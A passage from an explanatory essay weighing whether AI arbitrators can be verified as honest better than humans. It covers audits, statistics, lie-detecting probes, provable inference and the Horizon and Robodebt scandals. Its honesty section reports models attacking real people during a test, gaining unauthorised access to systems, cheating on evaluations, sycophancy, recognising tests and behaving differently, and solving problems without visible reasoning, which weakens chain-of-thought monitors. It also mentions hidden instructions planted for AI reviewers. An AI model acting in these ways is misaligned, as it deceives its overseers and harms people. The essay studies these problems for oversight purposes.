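One version of this worry can be tested. If a model only matches surface patterns, it should go wrong when the pattern and the legal reason lead to different answers. Posner and Saran's cases test this quite well. GPT-4o disregarded a sympathetic portrait of a defendant, which is a strong pattern in a text. In the accident case, swapping two place names reverses the correct answer while changing almost no other words, and GPT-5's answer changed correctly with each swap. Whatever the models were doing internally,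 their answers depended on the feature that the law makes decisive. This is good evidence against the testable version of the worry, at least for well-documented doctrine.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's own argument survives, because it grants the accuracy and objects to how the system reaches its answer. But the objection reaches further than AI. Posner complains that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and Spamann and Klöhn found the same gap in federal judges. If a verdict is acceptable only when the stated reasons really caused it, then a good many human verdicts are unacceptable too. (Whether a correct answer reached in the wrong way can bind anyone belongs with the right to decide.)

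### Do models give the same answer twice?

Models were less consistent on harder legal questions than in the accident case. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) asked leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, which side should win in 500 disputes taken from real cases. Even with randomness set as low as possible, the models sometimes named different winners when asked the identical question several times. *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (Choi, 2025) found that small changes in the phrasing of a question about the meaning of a legal text could change a model's answer considerably. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) re-examined experiments that had favoured AI interpretation and judged their results brittle and often arbitrary.

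The order of evidence also affects human judges, as does asking them for a provisional view partway through. Wills tested both effects in GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on simplified criminal cases, and found them weaker in the newer model but still present. The operator of an AI arbitrator can check for order effects by running the same file twice, once with the contractor's evidence first and once with the client's, and sending the case to a human if the winner changes. A human arbitrator can't repeat the case this way because they would remember the first reading.

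Differences between models are harder to deal with, because each model may be consistent in its own answers. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five systems whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and they can fully compensate the other side. Economists tend to approve of such a breach, while people who regard a contract as a promise tend not to. GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. Telling the models to act as attorneys moved some towards recommending breach and others away from it. The systems were giving advice, and the law would leave them less discretion if they were ruling on a dispute. Still, a court that bought one of them would be choosing a view of what contracts are for, probably without meaning to.

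A new version of a model may also decide cases differently, and not always better. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* describes a University of Maryland experiment in which OpenAI's o3 earned grades from A+ to B on law exams. A year later, GPT-5.5 did no better and perhaps slightly worse. *What is it like to be a Judge* treats the replacement of models as a fundamental objection to AI judges, since the model that heard a case may be gone before the appeal, whereas a human judge remains the same accountable person. The objection has some force regarding accountability, but AI has the advantage in consistency if the developer keeps the old version. An appeal body could then rerun the original model on the original file, whereas it can't recreate a human judge's state of mind on the day of the hearing.

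### How many cases would a fair trial need?

Suppose the arbitration association wanted to prove that its system errs in 7% of construction disputes and human arbitrators in 10%. It would need enough cases to tell this gap from luck. By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The usual formula for the number of cases on each side is:

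*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.07 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.07)² ≈ 1,350

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the two error rates would vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap to be detected. Because the gap is squared, small gaps take many cases to detect. Distinguishing a 9% error rate from a 10% one would take about 13,500 cases on each side.

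The AI system could work through 1,350 files quickly, but human judges would need 1,125 hours at 50 minutes a file, the time taken in Klerman and Spamann's experiment. Giving both sides the same files can reduce the number needed. If the system makes seven errors in every hundred cases and five of them fall in cases that the human also gets wrong, about 600 shared files would be enough. The files also have to differ. Running one accident case 1,350 times would measure how consistent the model is on that case, but would provide very little evidence about its error rate in construction disputes.

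### Who marks the answers?

Researchers with enough money and patience can collect the cases. Setting a standard of error is harder, because someone has to decide which 7% and which 10% of the decisions are wrong. Nathalie Smuha argues, in an article featured in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), that any attempt to improve judging with AI presupposes an ideal of good judging. Her own ideal includes human virtues as well as knowledge of the law, and a test built on it would differ from Klerman and Spamann's.

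Some parts of an arbitrator's work have a checkable answer. In *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman and his co-authors hid one negotiated term in real contracts, invented a dispute that depended on it, and asked readers to choose the missing term from four options. Ordinary people got it right about half the time, and law students and lawyers did only slightly better. Language models were right nearly nine times in ten. That skill would be useful in the office dispute, where the contract doesn't say who pays for a supplier's delay. But the experimenters could check each answer against the term the parties had written, and a contract with a true gap has no such term.

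Another possible standard for a correct decision is whatever the highest court decides. In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) had four models forecast every argued case in the US Supreme Court's term that began in October 2025. Some forecasts were surprisingly accurate, though the usual measures overstated how good the models were. Even perfect forecasts would show only that a model can predict what the justices will do, including their mistakes.

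For open questions, the remaining option is to have experts judge answers without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them. Salinas et al. (2026) had professors do this with answers to law students' questions, many of which had no single correct answer. The professors preferred the models' answers and flagged 3.53% of them as harmful, compared with 12.06% of answers written by other professors. The preferences were consistent across evaluators, so experts can share a standard even when a legal question has no single answer. However, explaining law to a student differs greatly from ruling against someone, and experts who agree can still be wrong.

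If the panel marks 5% of cases wrongly at random, true error rates of 7% for the system and 10% for the human arbitrator look like 11.3% and 14%, and the trial needs about 2,400 cases on each side instead of 1,350. Mistakes that the panel shares with one side are worse. Suppose that in four cases out of every hundred, the panel makes the same mistake as the human and the system gets the case right. The panel then marks the human's four wrong answers as right and the system's four right answers as wrong. The human's error rate appears to be 6% and the system's 11%, which reverses the true order, and a bigger trial would only make everyone more confident of the wrong result. The association runs this risk because its obvious answer key is its archive of past awards, all written by human arbitrators. A panel of AI models would create the same problem in the system's favour.

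The panel would also have to consider the size of the errors, not just their number. An arbitrator whose awards are off by $500 in ten cases does less harm than a system that awards the whole $20,000 to the wrong side in seven cases.

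## Can an AI system's honesty be verified better than a person's?

People can test an AI system's honesty in more ways than a person's, and can repeat the tests thousands of times. But as of late 2026, the results still justify less confidence than the number of tests suggests, because leading models often suspect it when they are being tested and can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Testers can establish some narrow properties well, such as whether the parties' names affect a system's rulings, but they can't yet establish that a system is honest in general.

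### How parties check a human arbitrator

The client with the uneven floor can ask about the arbitrator's track record, read the interests she discloses, question her before the appointment, study the reasons she gives for her decision and sometimes appeal it. He won't learn much about her honesty from any of these.

People know an arbitrator's track record mostly through hearsay, because arbitration awards are usually confidential. The parties also rely on her to disclose her own conflicts of interest. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), a painting subcontractor discovered only after the award that the neutral arbitrator, an engineering consultant, had earned about $12,000 from the main contractor over four or five years, partly for work on the projects in dispute. The US Supreme Court set the award aside, although nobody alleged actual bias. Disclosure can also make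 bias worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than advisers who didn't, and that the people they advised didn't correct for it enough.

Lawyers can cross-examine a witness but not the arbitrator who has ruled against them. Even if they could, they might not catch a lie, because people are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments with more than 24,000 participants, who correctly distinguished lies from truths 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Cross-examination works better when the lawyer has evidence that contradicts the witness, such as an email.

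Written reasons expose bad logic and invented cases, as they did in Quebec, but an arbitrator who favours contractors can usually find respectable reasons for ruling their way. An appeal brings in a second person, but courts that review awards mostly don't reconsider the merits, so a slanted reading of an ambiguous clause will usually stand.

These checks have the advantage of deterring dishonesty. An arbitrator who takes a bribe risks her income and perhaps prison, so even a check that seldom catches anyone may keep her honest. A model has no career to lose, although the risk of losing business may deter its developer.

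### McCormack's comparison

Bridget McCormack, the president of the American Arbitration Association and a former chief justice of Michigan, thinks people hold AI to a stricter standard than they apply to judges. The association's *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* (2025) summarises her argument that judges and arbitrators routinely make high-stakes decisions by reasoning others can't always see, whereas developers can build AI systems to show their work and be audited. The comparison deserves serious consideration, although the association offers such a system and so has an interest in the conclusion.

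She could have added that the reasons people do give may be inventions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which people in a shop chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. Similarly, the federal judges in Spamann and Klöhn's war crimes appeal wrote about a precedent that had made no measurable difference to their decisions. A party who insists that an AI system's stated reasons must be the real cause of its ruling is therefore asking for something no human arbitrator can guarantee.

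This shows that people are opaque, but AI systems may be opaque too. A model's explanation of its own decision is only a claim, and its reasoning can be unsound. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, attempted a cyberattack on real people during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In simulated repeats, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

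McCormack's point about audits is stronger than her point about explanations, because auditors can examine an AI system in ways that nobody can examine a judge.

### Exchanging the names

In one such audit, testers rerun a case with a single detail changed. Suppose the AI arbitrator's owner sells software to a building firm called Alder. Testers take 200 closed files in which Alder faced another firm, Birch. They run each file unchanged, then swap the two names throughout and run it again. Nothing of legal importance has changed, so the same side of the contract should win both times.

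Suppose the outcome changes in 30 of the 200 files, meaning that in each the ruling favored the same name rather than the same side. If the changes are noise, the rulings should favor Alder about as often as Birch. If they favor Alder in 24 of the 30, noise is a poor explanation, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about once in 700 attempts.

As with reversing the order of the evidence, nobody can run this test on a human arbitrator. Researchers can send matched files to many judges and find a bias in the group, but they can't tell which judges have it. With an AI system, they can find the bias in the same decision-maker that the parties will use. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models of the time for advice about a named person, for example in a car purchase, and changed only the name. The advice was systematically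 worse for names common among women and racial minorities, and worst for names common among Black women.

Swapping names can't reveal a bias towards contractors in general, because swapping "contractor" and "client" changes the legal question. Testers would need pairs of invented disputes in which the same gap in the contract hurts the contractor in one and the client in the other. Lawyers would have to agree that both disputes deserve the same treatment. A system might also treat every name in the test fairly and still favour one that nobody tested.

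### Three thousand trials without a lie

Suppose testers give the system 3,000 disputes in which a lie would help one side, and they find no lies. The system may still lie occasionally. If it lies at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no lies in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers can reject any rate that would make their clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is:

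*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 trials it gives 0.1%, or one lie in a thousand disputes.

By the same formula, a good human record proves little, which gives the AI system a real advantage. If the arbitrator has issued 200 awards and nobody has shown any to be dishonest, the bound is 1.5%, assuming someone would have exposed every dishonest award. If parties discover only one in ten, the bound rises to about 15%.

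But the bound of 0.1% holds only if real cases resemble the tested ones. Suppose 2% of real disputes involve a customer of the system's owner, and none of the 3,000 test cases did. The test then provides no evidence about that 2%, and the system could lie in all of them. The graders must also be able to recognise a lie, and they must rule out cheating on the test, because a model that exploits a flaw in a task can appear to have done it. AISI reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

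A very large search can miss things too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review. No court could examine its judges' conduct on anything like this scale. But Claude was reviewing Claude transcripts, and Anthropic found those missed by the first scan only because it was assembling material for an outside evaluator.

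### When the model suspects a test

A model's behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to its behaviour in use when the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it may be under test. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception in AI systems, warns that a deceptive model with this awareness might appear harmless in a test and act differently afterwards.

A worked example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one AI system in ten is dishonest, and that there is an honesty test which honest systems pass 95% of the time and dishonest ones 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 systems, 855 honest ones and 20 dishonest ones pass. The chance that a system is dishonest, once it has passed, is:

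(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.020 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

If dishonest systems recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, the chance that a system that passes is dishonest becomes 0.090 ÷ 0.945, or about 9.5%. The parties began at 10%, so they have learned almost nothing from the test.

Repeating the second kind of test doesn't help much. After a system passes ten of them, the chance that it is dishonest is still about 6%, which is higher than after a single pass on the first kind. The true figure is probably higher still, because the calculation treats the ten tests as independent, and a system that recognises one will probably recognise the others. A person's reputation might be no better as evidence. If 95% of honest arbitrators and 80% of dishonest ones keep a clean reputation, having one lowers the chance that an arbitrator is dishonest only from 10% to 8.6%. So the AI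 system's advantage over the arbitrator in this example depends almost entirely on whether the system can recognise the test.

The leading models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of models. In 96% of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

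The 96% measures suspicion, which does not necessarily change what a model does. Anthropic has its own measure that comes closer to capturing such changes. Investigators examine the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scores how far awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that the score was high in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of the size of the effect on behaviour, or even of its direction.

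Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they think they are being tested. The blogger akulakov reports in *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning* that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview, an earlier model, it cooperated with misuse and deceived people slightly but consistently more often. This suggests that tests make the model look better behaved than it is. But Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated, so believing that a situation is simulated can also accompany worse behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thought the situation was simulated.

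Good behaviour is harder to interpret. AISI found that two earlier Claude models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic also disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in such tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the competing explanations as improved training and awareness of the test.

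The problem of models recognizing tests may be easier to manage in arbitration than in these experiments. The risk comes from a model that can tell tests from real use, since one that suspected a test everywhere would have no reason to behave differently in the two. Testers struggle to imitate the internet convincingly, but a closed file from last year's construction disputes looks just like a live one. The American Arbitration Association already compares its system's outcomes with those of experienced arbitrators. It could also mix test files into the ordinary caseload, some with names swapped, and the system would have few clues about which files were tests.

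Plans for handing over larger decisions can't rely on this. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AI systems take over nearly all the work of managing AI risks, much of which nobody could check. It mostly assumes that someone has separately solved the problem of models that scheme, or that behave differently because they notice they are being tested.

### Reading the written reasoning

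Most leading models write a chain of thought, or working text, before they answer. A person, or more often a second AI model, can monitor it for signs of a bad motive. If the AI arbitrator writes that the contractor is a customer of the arbitrator's owner and then looks for grounds to excuse the delay, the monitor can catch a bias that would not show in the award. A human arbitrator's first thoughts about a case leave no such record.

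The method works only if the text reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers measures of legibility (whether a human can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the answer). It distinguishes both from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. A clear and complete argument for the contractor would score well on both measures, even if the model's choice was fixed before it wrote anything. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five successive conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 77% of the time.

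Researchers expected this kind of evidence to get weaker. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that readable reasoning might depend on how developers trained models at the time. Early results were reassuring for a while. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study, found most leading models fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over the content of their written reasoning.

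By December AISI's tests showed a decline in monitorability. Earlier models could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes without writing any working, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve 40-minute problems this way. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind these findings, adds that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

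These times are for mathematics and may differ for law, but a lawyer would need less than 40 minutes for many of the questions in a $20,000 dispute. A model that can settle such questions without writing out its reasoning could pick a winner first and write the reasoning afterwards, the same fault that people showed in the stockings experiment. So the AI system is losing some of its advantage over the human arbitrator under this method of verification.

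Developers can't easily avoid the decline, because it comes partly from what makes models better. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied OpenAI's models at several stages of training. Models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some design changes had the same effect. Later training by trial and reward, and training on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over what its reasoning revealed. Wang and colleagues call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for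 the link with text prediction and asks all leading developers to publish their figures.

Further training may remedy this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final answer. This improved monitoring in all three models tested, whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons. But reasoning that predicts a ruling may not reveal the motive for it. A model could write a page that clearly points to a ruling for the contractor and never mention that the contractor is a customer.

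AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. Favouring one side in a small dispute isn't hard to hide and doesn't take much reasoning, so monitoring is a poor check on an AI arbitrator.

### Looking for lies inside the model

A model's internal activity offers evidence about its honesty that doesn't depend on what it writes. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers record these while the model gives answers they know to be honest or dishonest, and fit a simple statistical classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. They can then run the probe on the activations from new answers.

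Under favourable conditions, probes detect deception far better than people detect it in each other. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested one on Llama 3.3, a model whose weights (the numbers that define it) are public. The deceptive behaviour included concealing insider trading. When they set the probe to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

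A later paper, *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025), supported their caution. It tested existing detectors on more than 72,000 honest and dishonest responses from four models, covering different kinds of lies and reasons for lying. The detectors systematically missed some kinds, especially where a reader couldn't tell from the transcript alone whether the model had lied, which is when parties would most want a detector. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither shows how well probes work on the models an arbitration body would choose today.

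Even a probe as good as the one on Llama would produce mostly false alarms if lies were rare. Suppose an AI arbitrator issues 20,000 awards and lies in 20 of them. A probe that catches 95% of lies and raises false alarms on 1% of honest awards would flag 19 dishonest awards and about 200 honest ones. A flag would therefore justify having a human reopen the case, but not annulling the award.

A probe also learns whatever distinguished the honest from the dishonest examples in its training data, which might be lying or something that accompanied it, such as an instruction to play a dishonest character. An AI system can also favour one side without lying. If the arbitrator has learned from old awards to read every unclear clause in the contractor's favour, its reading may match what it internally represents as correct, in which case even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

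### Is it the same model?

All this evidence is about the model the testers examined. The operator might run a cheaper model instead, or an attacker might alter the output, and in either case the award would look ordinary to the parties.

Anthropic and academic collaborators have built FlashProve, a prototype for proving which model produced a response. As Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains, the provider first commits to a model with a kind of fingerprint of its weights, then proves that this model produced each response. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that one commitment takes 39 minutes to compute and covers about 16 million requests. The article also reports that a user downloads 6.5 megabytes for the commitment, plus about 19 megabytes of proof for a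 request of roughly a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), and can check that proof in 17 seconds.

Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model, which is too much for everyday chat but more manageable for an arbitration. The prover handles about 110 tokens a second on one processor, so a case with 50,000 tokens of documents and reasoning would take under eight minutes if that speed held for long files. However, the prototype ran on Llama 4 Maverick, and a stronger model might need more computing.

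FlashProve would show the parties which model had produced an award. With a human arbitrator, they often can't know who did the reasoning. The Quebec court had to infer from invented citations that the arbitrator had not done his own. The proof would not show that the model was honest, that the operator had given it fair instructions, or that nobody had tampered with the evidence. Anthropic also warns that the published paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code may not match exactly, so someone has to compare them by hand.

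### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

In August 2026 Anthropic used many of these kinds of evidence to argue that there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by acting on aims their developers did not intend. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic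 withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic was less open in November, when METR assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The people affected by the decisions may therefore be unable to carry out checks that are possible in principle.

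An argument that a model would never cause a catastrophe is also little help to the client with the uneven floor, because the same model could still add $5,000 to an award and write a plausible paragraph to justify it.

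## How can verification mislead?

Even if researchers solve these problems with testing, so that a system that passes an honesty test is honest, people could still be wrong to trust its rulings. Misplaced verification means trusting something because someone checked it, when they did not check what the trust depends on. A house buyer makes this mistake if she relies on a roof survey and the trouble is in the drains.

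### What a sound test can leave out

A test of honesty doesn't measure competence. The AI arbitrator could be honest and still apply a time limit that the legislature changed last year. The test doesn't measure values either, and their influence is harder to spot because the ruling may contain no mistake. In *Ruxley Electronics v Forsyth* (1995), an English builder had made a swimming pool nine inches shallower than the contract required. It was still safe to dive into, and the property had lost no value. Rebuilding would have cost £21,560, but the trial judge awarded £2,500 for lost enjoyment. The Court of Appeal awarded the full cost of rebuilding, and the House of Lords restored the £2,500. Nobody doubted the judges' honesty. The client with the uneven floor has much the same claim, and his award could depend mostly on whether the system tends to award the cost of repair or a sum for lost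 enjoyment.

Testers may also examine the model but ignore the instructions and software around it. Suppose the operator instructs the AI arbitrator to treat a site diary as reliable unless a document contradicts it. This favours contractors, who keep site diaries, over their clients, who don't. Or suppose the upload page silently rejects large files, so the client's photographs of the floor never arrive. Even a sound model would then decide without them. Courts already have this problem. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions the cover-up of a bug in the English court service's software that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear. Outsiders often have no way to look for such faults. According to the Knight Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem*, US freedom of information law doesn't directly cover the companies that supply AI tools to government,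 and these companies often claim that their code is a trade secret. Nearly half of the 157 uses of AI in one study of federal agencies came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them.

A test result also goes out of date when the operator changes the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said afterwards that the update had done well in its usual tests, none of which specifically measured flattery. Parties can protect themselves by insisting on proof that the tested version produced their award. But an operator who finds a bug in that version must then either leave it in place or release an untested fix.

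The parties' behaviour may change too. Testers usually try a system on documents that people wrote for human readers, but once it decides real disputes, people will write for the system, and some will cheat. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing hidden instructions to AI reviewers to be positive, for example in white text on a white page. A filter can catch much of this, but not a contractor who runs a copy of the system herself, tries a hundred truthful versions of her argument and submits the one that does best. Lawyers have always tailored their arguments to the judge, but they can't test a hundred versions on her first. Suppose differences in wording alone give awards a standard deviation of $1,500. The best of a hundred drafts would then be worth about $3,800 more than a typical one, assuming that wording works as well in the real case as in rehearsal.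 (The largest of a hundred normally distributed values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.) The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator already offers parties this kind of rehearsal.

### Who pays the certifier?

Whoever issues the certificate may have a reason to be lenient. If the AI arbitrator's owner hires the testing firm and can hire a different one next year, the firm has an interest in finding few problems.

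An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid can greatly affect their honesty. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For about half of 473 plants, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India*, instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Still, the auditors became more truthful without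 new skills or equipment. An arbitration body could similarly put part of each case fee into a pool to pay testers chosen by a regulator.

### Horizon

In three public scandals, officials trusted a machine's output over the people who disputed it. None of the machines was AI in the modern sense.

In 1999, the UK's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, recorded their transactions on it. When Horizon showed that a branch should hold more money than it did, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on evidence from Horizon.

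Post Office auditors visited branches, counted the cash and stamps, and compared the total with Horizon's figure. They did not check whether Horizon's figure was correct, although that was the figure in dispute. When 555 subpostmasters sued, the High Court examined Horizon and found in December 2019 that its bugs could create shortfalls. The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

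Horizon got most transactions right, but its overall accuracy was weak evidence that any particular subpostmaster had stolen. Suppose the software creates a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly accounts, and subpostmasters steal in another one of every 10,000. A million monthly accounts would then include about 100 false shortfalls and 100 thefts. About half of the subpostmasters with reported shortfalls would be innocent, even though the software gets 99.99% of accounts right.

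Subpostmasters objected from the start, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records that could have proved them right. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington, rang the Post Office's helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He could not afford a lawyer, and in 2007 the judge ruled that he had to prove the accounts he had signed were wrong. He lost, and the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, found that Post Office employees knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, but that for all practical purposes the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

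### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law made such prosecutions easier. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes the classic rule that, without evidence to the contrary, "the courts will presume that mechanical instruments were in order". The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains how the rule came to cover computers. From 1984, a party who relied on a computer's output had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing this requirement, as the Post Office had wanted, and from 2000 courts presumed that the computer had worked properly. A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution must then prove that it was not. But the defendant needs evidence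 of a possible fault, and the prosecution or its supplier usually holds that evidence.

People disagree about how much harm was done by the legal presumption that computers are reliable. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports that a member of the House of Lords who proposed overturning it wrote that it had contributed to miscarriages of justice, including the Horizon scandal. According to DIGIT, the government has instead blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and has pointed out that a new rule wouldn't stop a party from misleading the court. That is true, but the presumption made such failures easier, because the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon was working when a shortfall appeared, as Computer Weekly notes. If the Post Office had needed to prove this, someone would have had to check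 for bugs before each trial or falsely claim to have done so.

Attempts in 2026 to remove the presumption have so far failed. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring the 1984 rule in February. In March she proposed a milder version that would still let courts accept unchallenged computer evidence. She withdrew both amendments, the second after the government offered to change the rules of court instead. Parallel Parliament also records ministers' standing objection that almost every criminal case involves computer evidence, so proving its reliability each time would cause long delays. Baroness Kidron replied that if such evidence is everywhere, being able to challenge it in law is even more important. Lord Arbuthnot, citing a letter from the minister, told the House of Lords that France, Germany and India all require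 more proof than England does and that their criminal courts still function.

The promised change is modest and would leave the presumption in place. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* describes it as a way to encourage compliance with conditions that the law already sets for computer records. The committee approved a draft that day for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The next amendments to the rules, made on 29 June, did not cover the part on hearsay, where the change was due to appear.

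The Post Office is defending convictions based on Capture, the software some branches used before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords that one convicted woman has died and that her elderly husband now has to wait for the appeal. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office in June 2026 that there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

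### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a largely automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. The scheme divided a person's yearly income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 and treated the result as their income in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The scheme would calculate that they earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits, and the government would demand money back.

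The tax data were mostly correct, and so was the division of yearly income into fortnights. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the system's rules and reported that the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it raised them. But a yearly total can't show what someone earned in a given fortnight, and the Ombudsman's report did not settle whether the law allowed the government to estimate fortnightly income this way. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that it did not. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and that officials had kept the legal advice from the cabinet and misled the Ombudsman.

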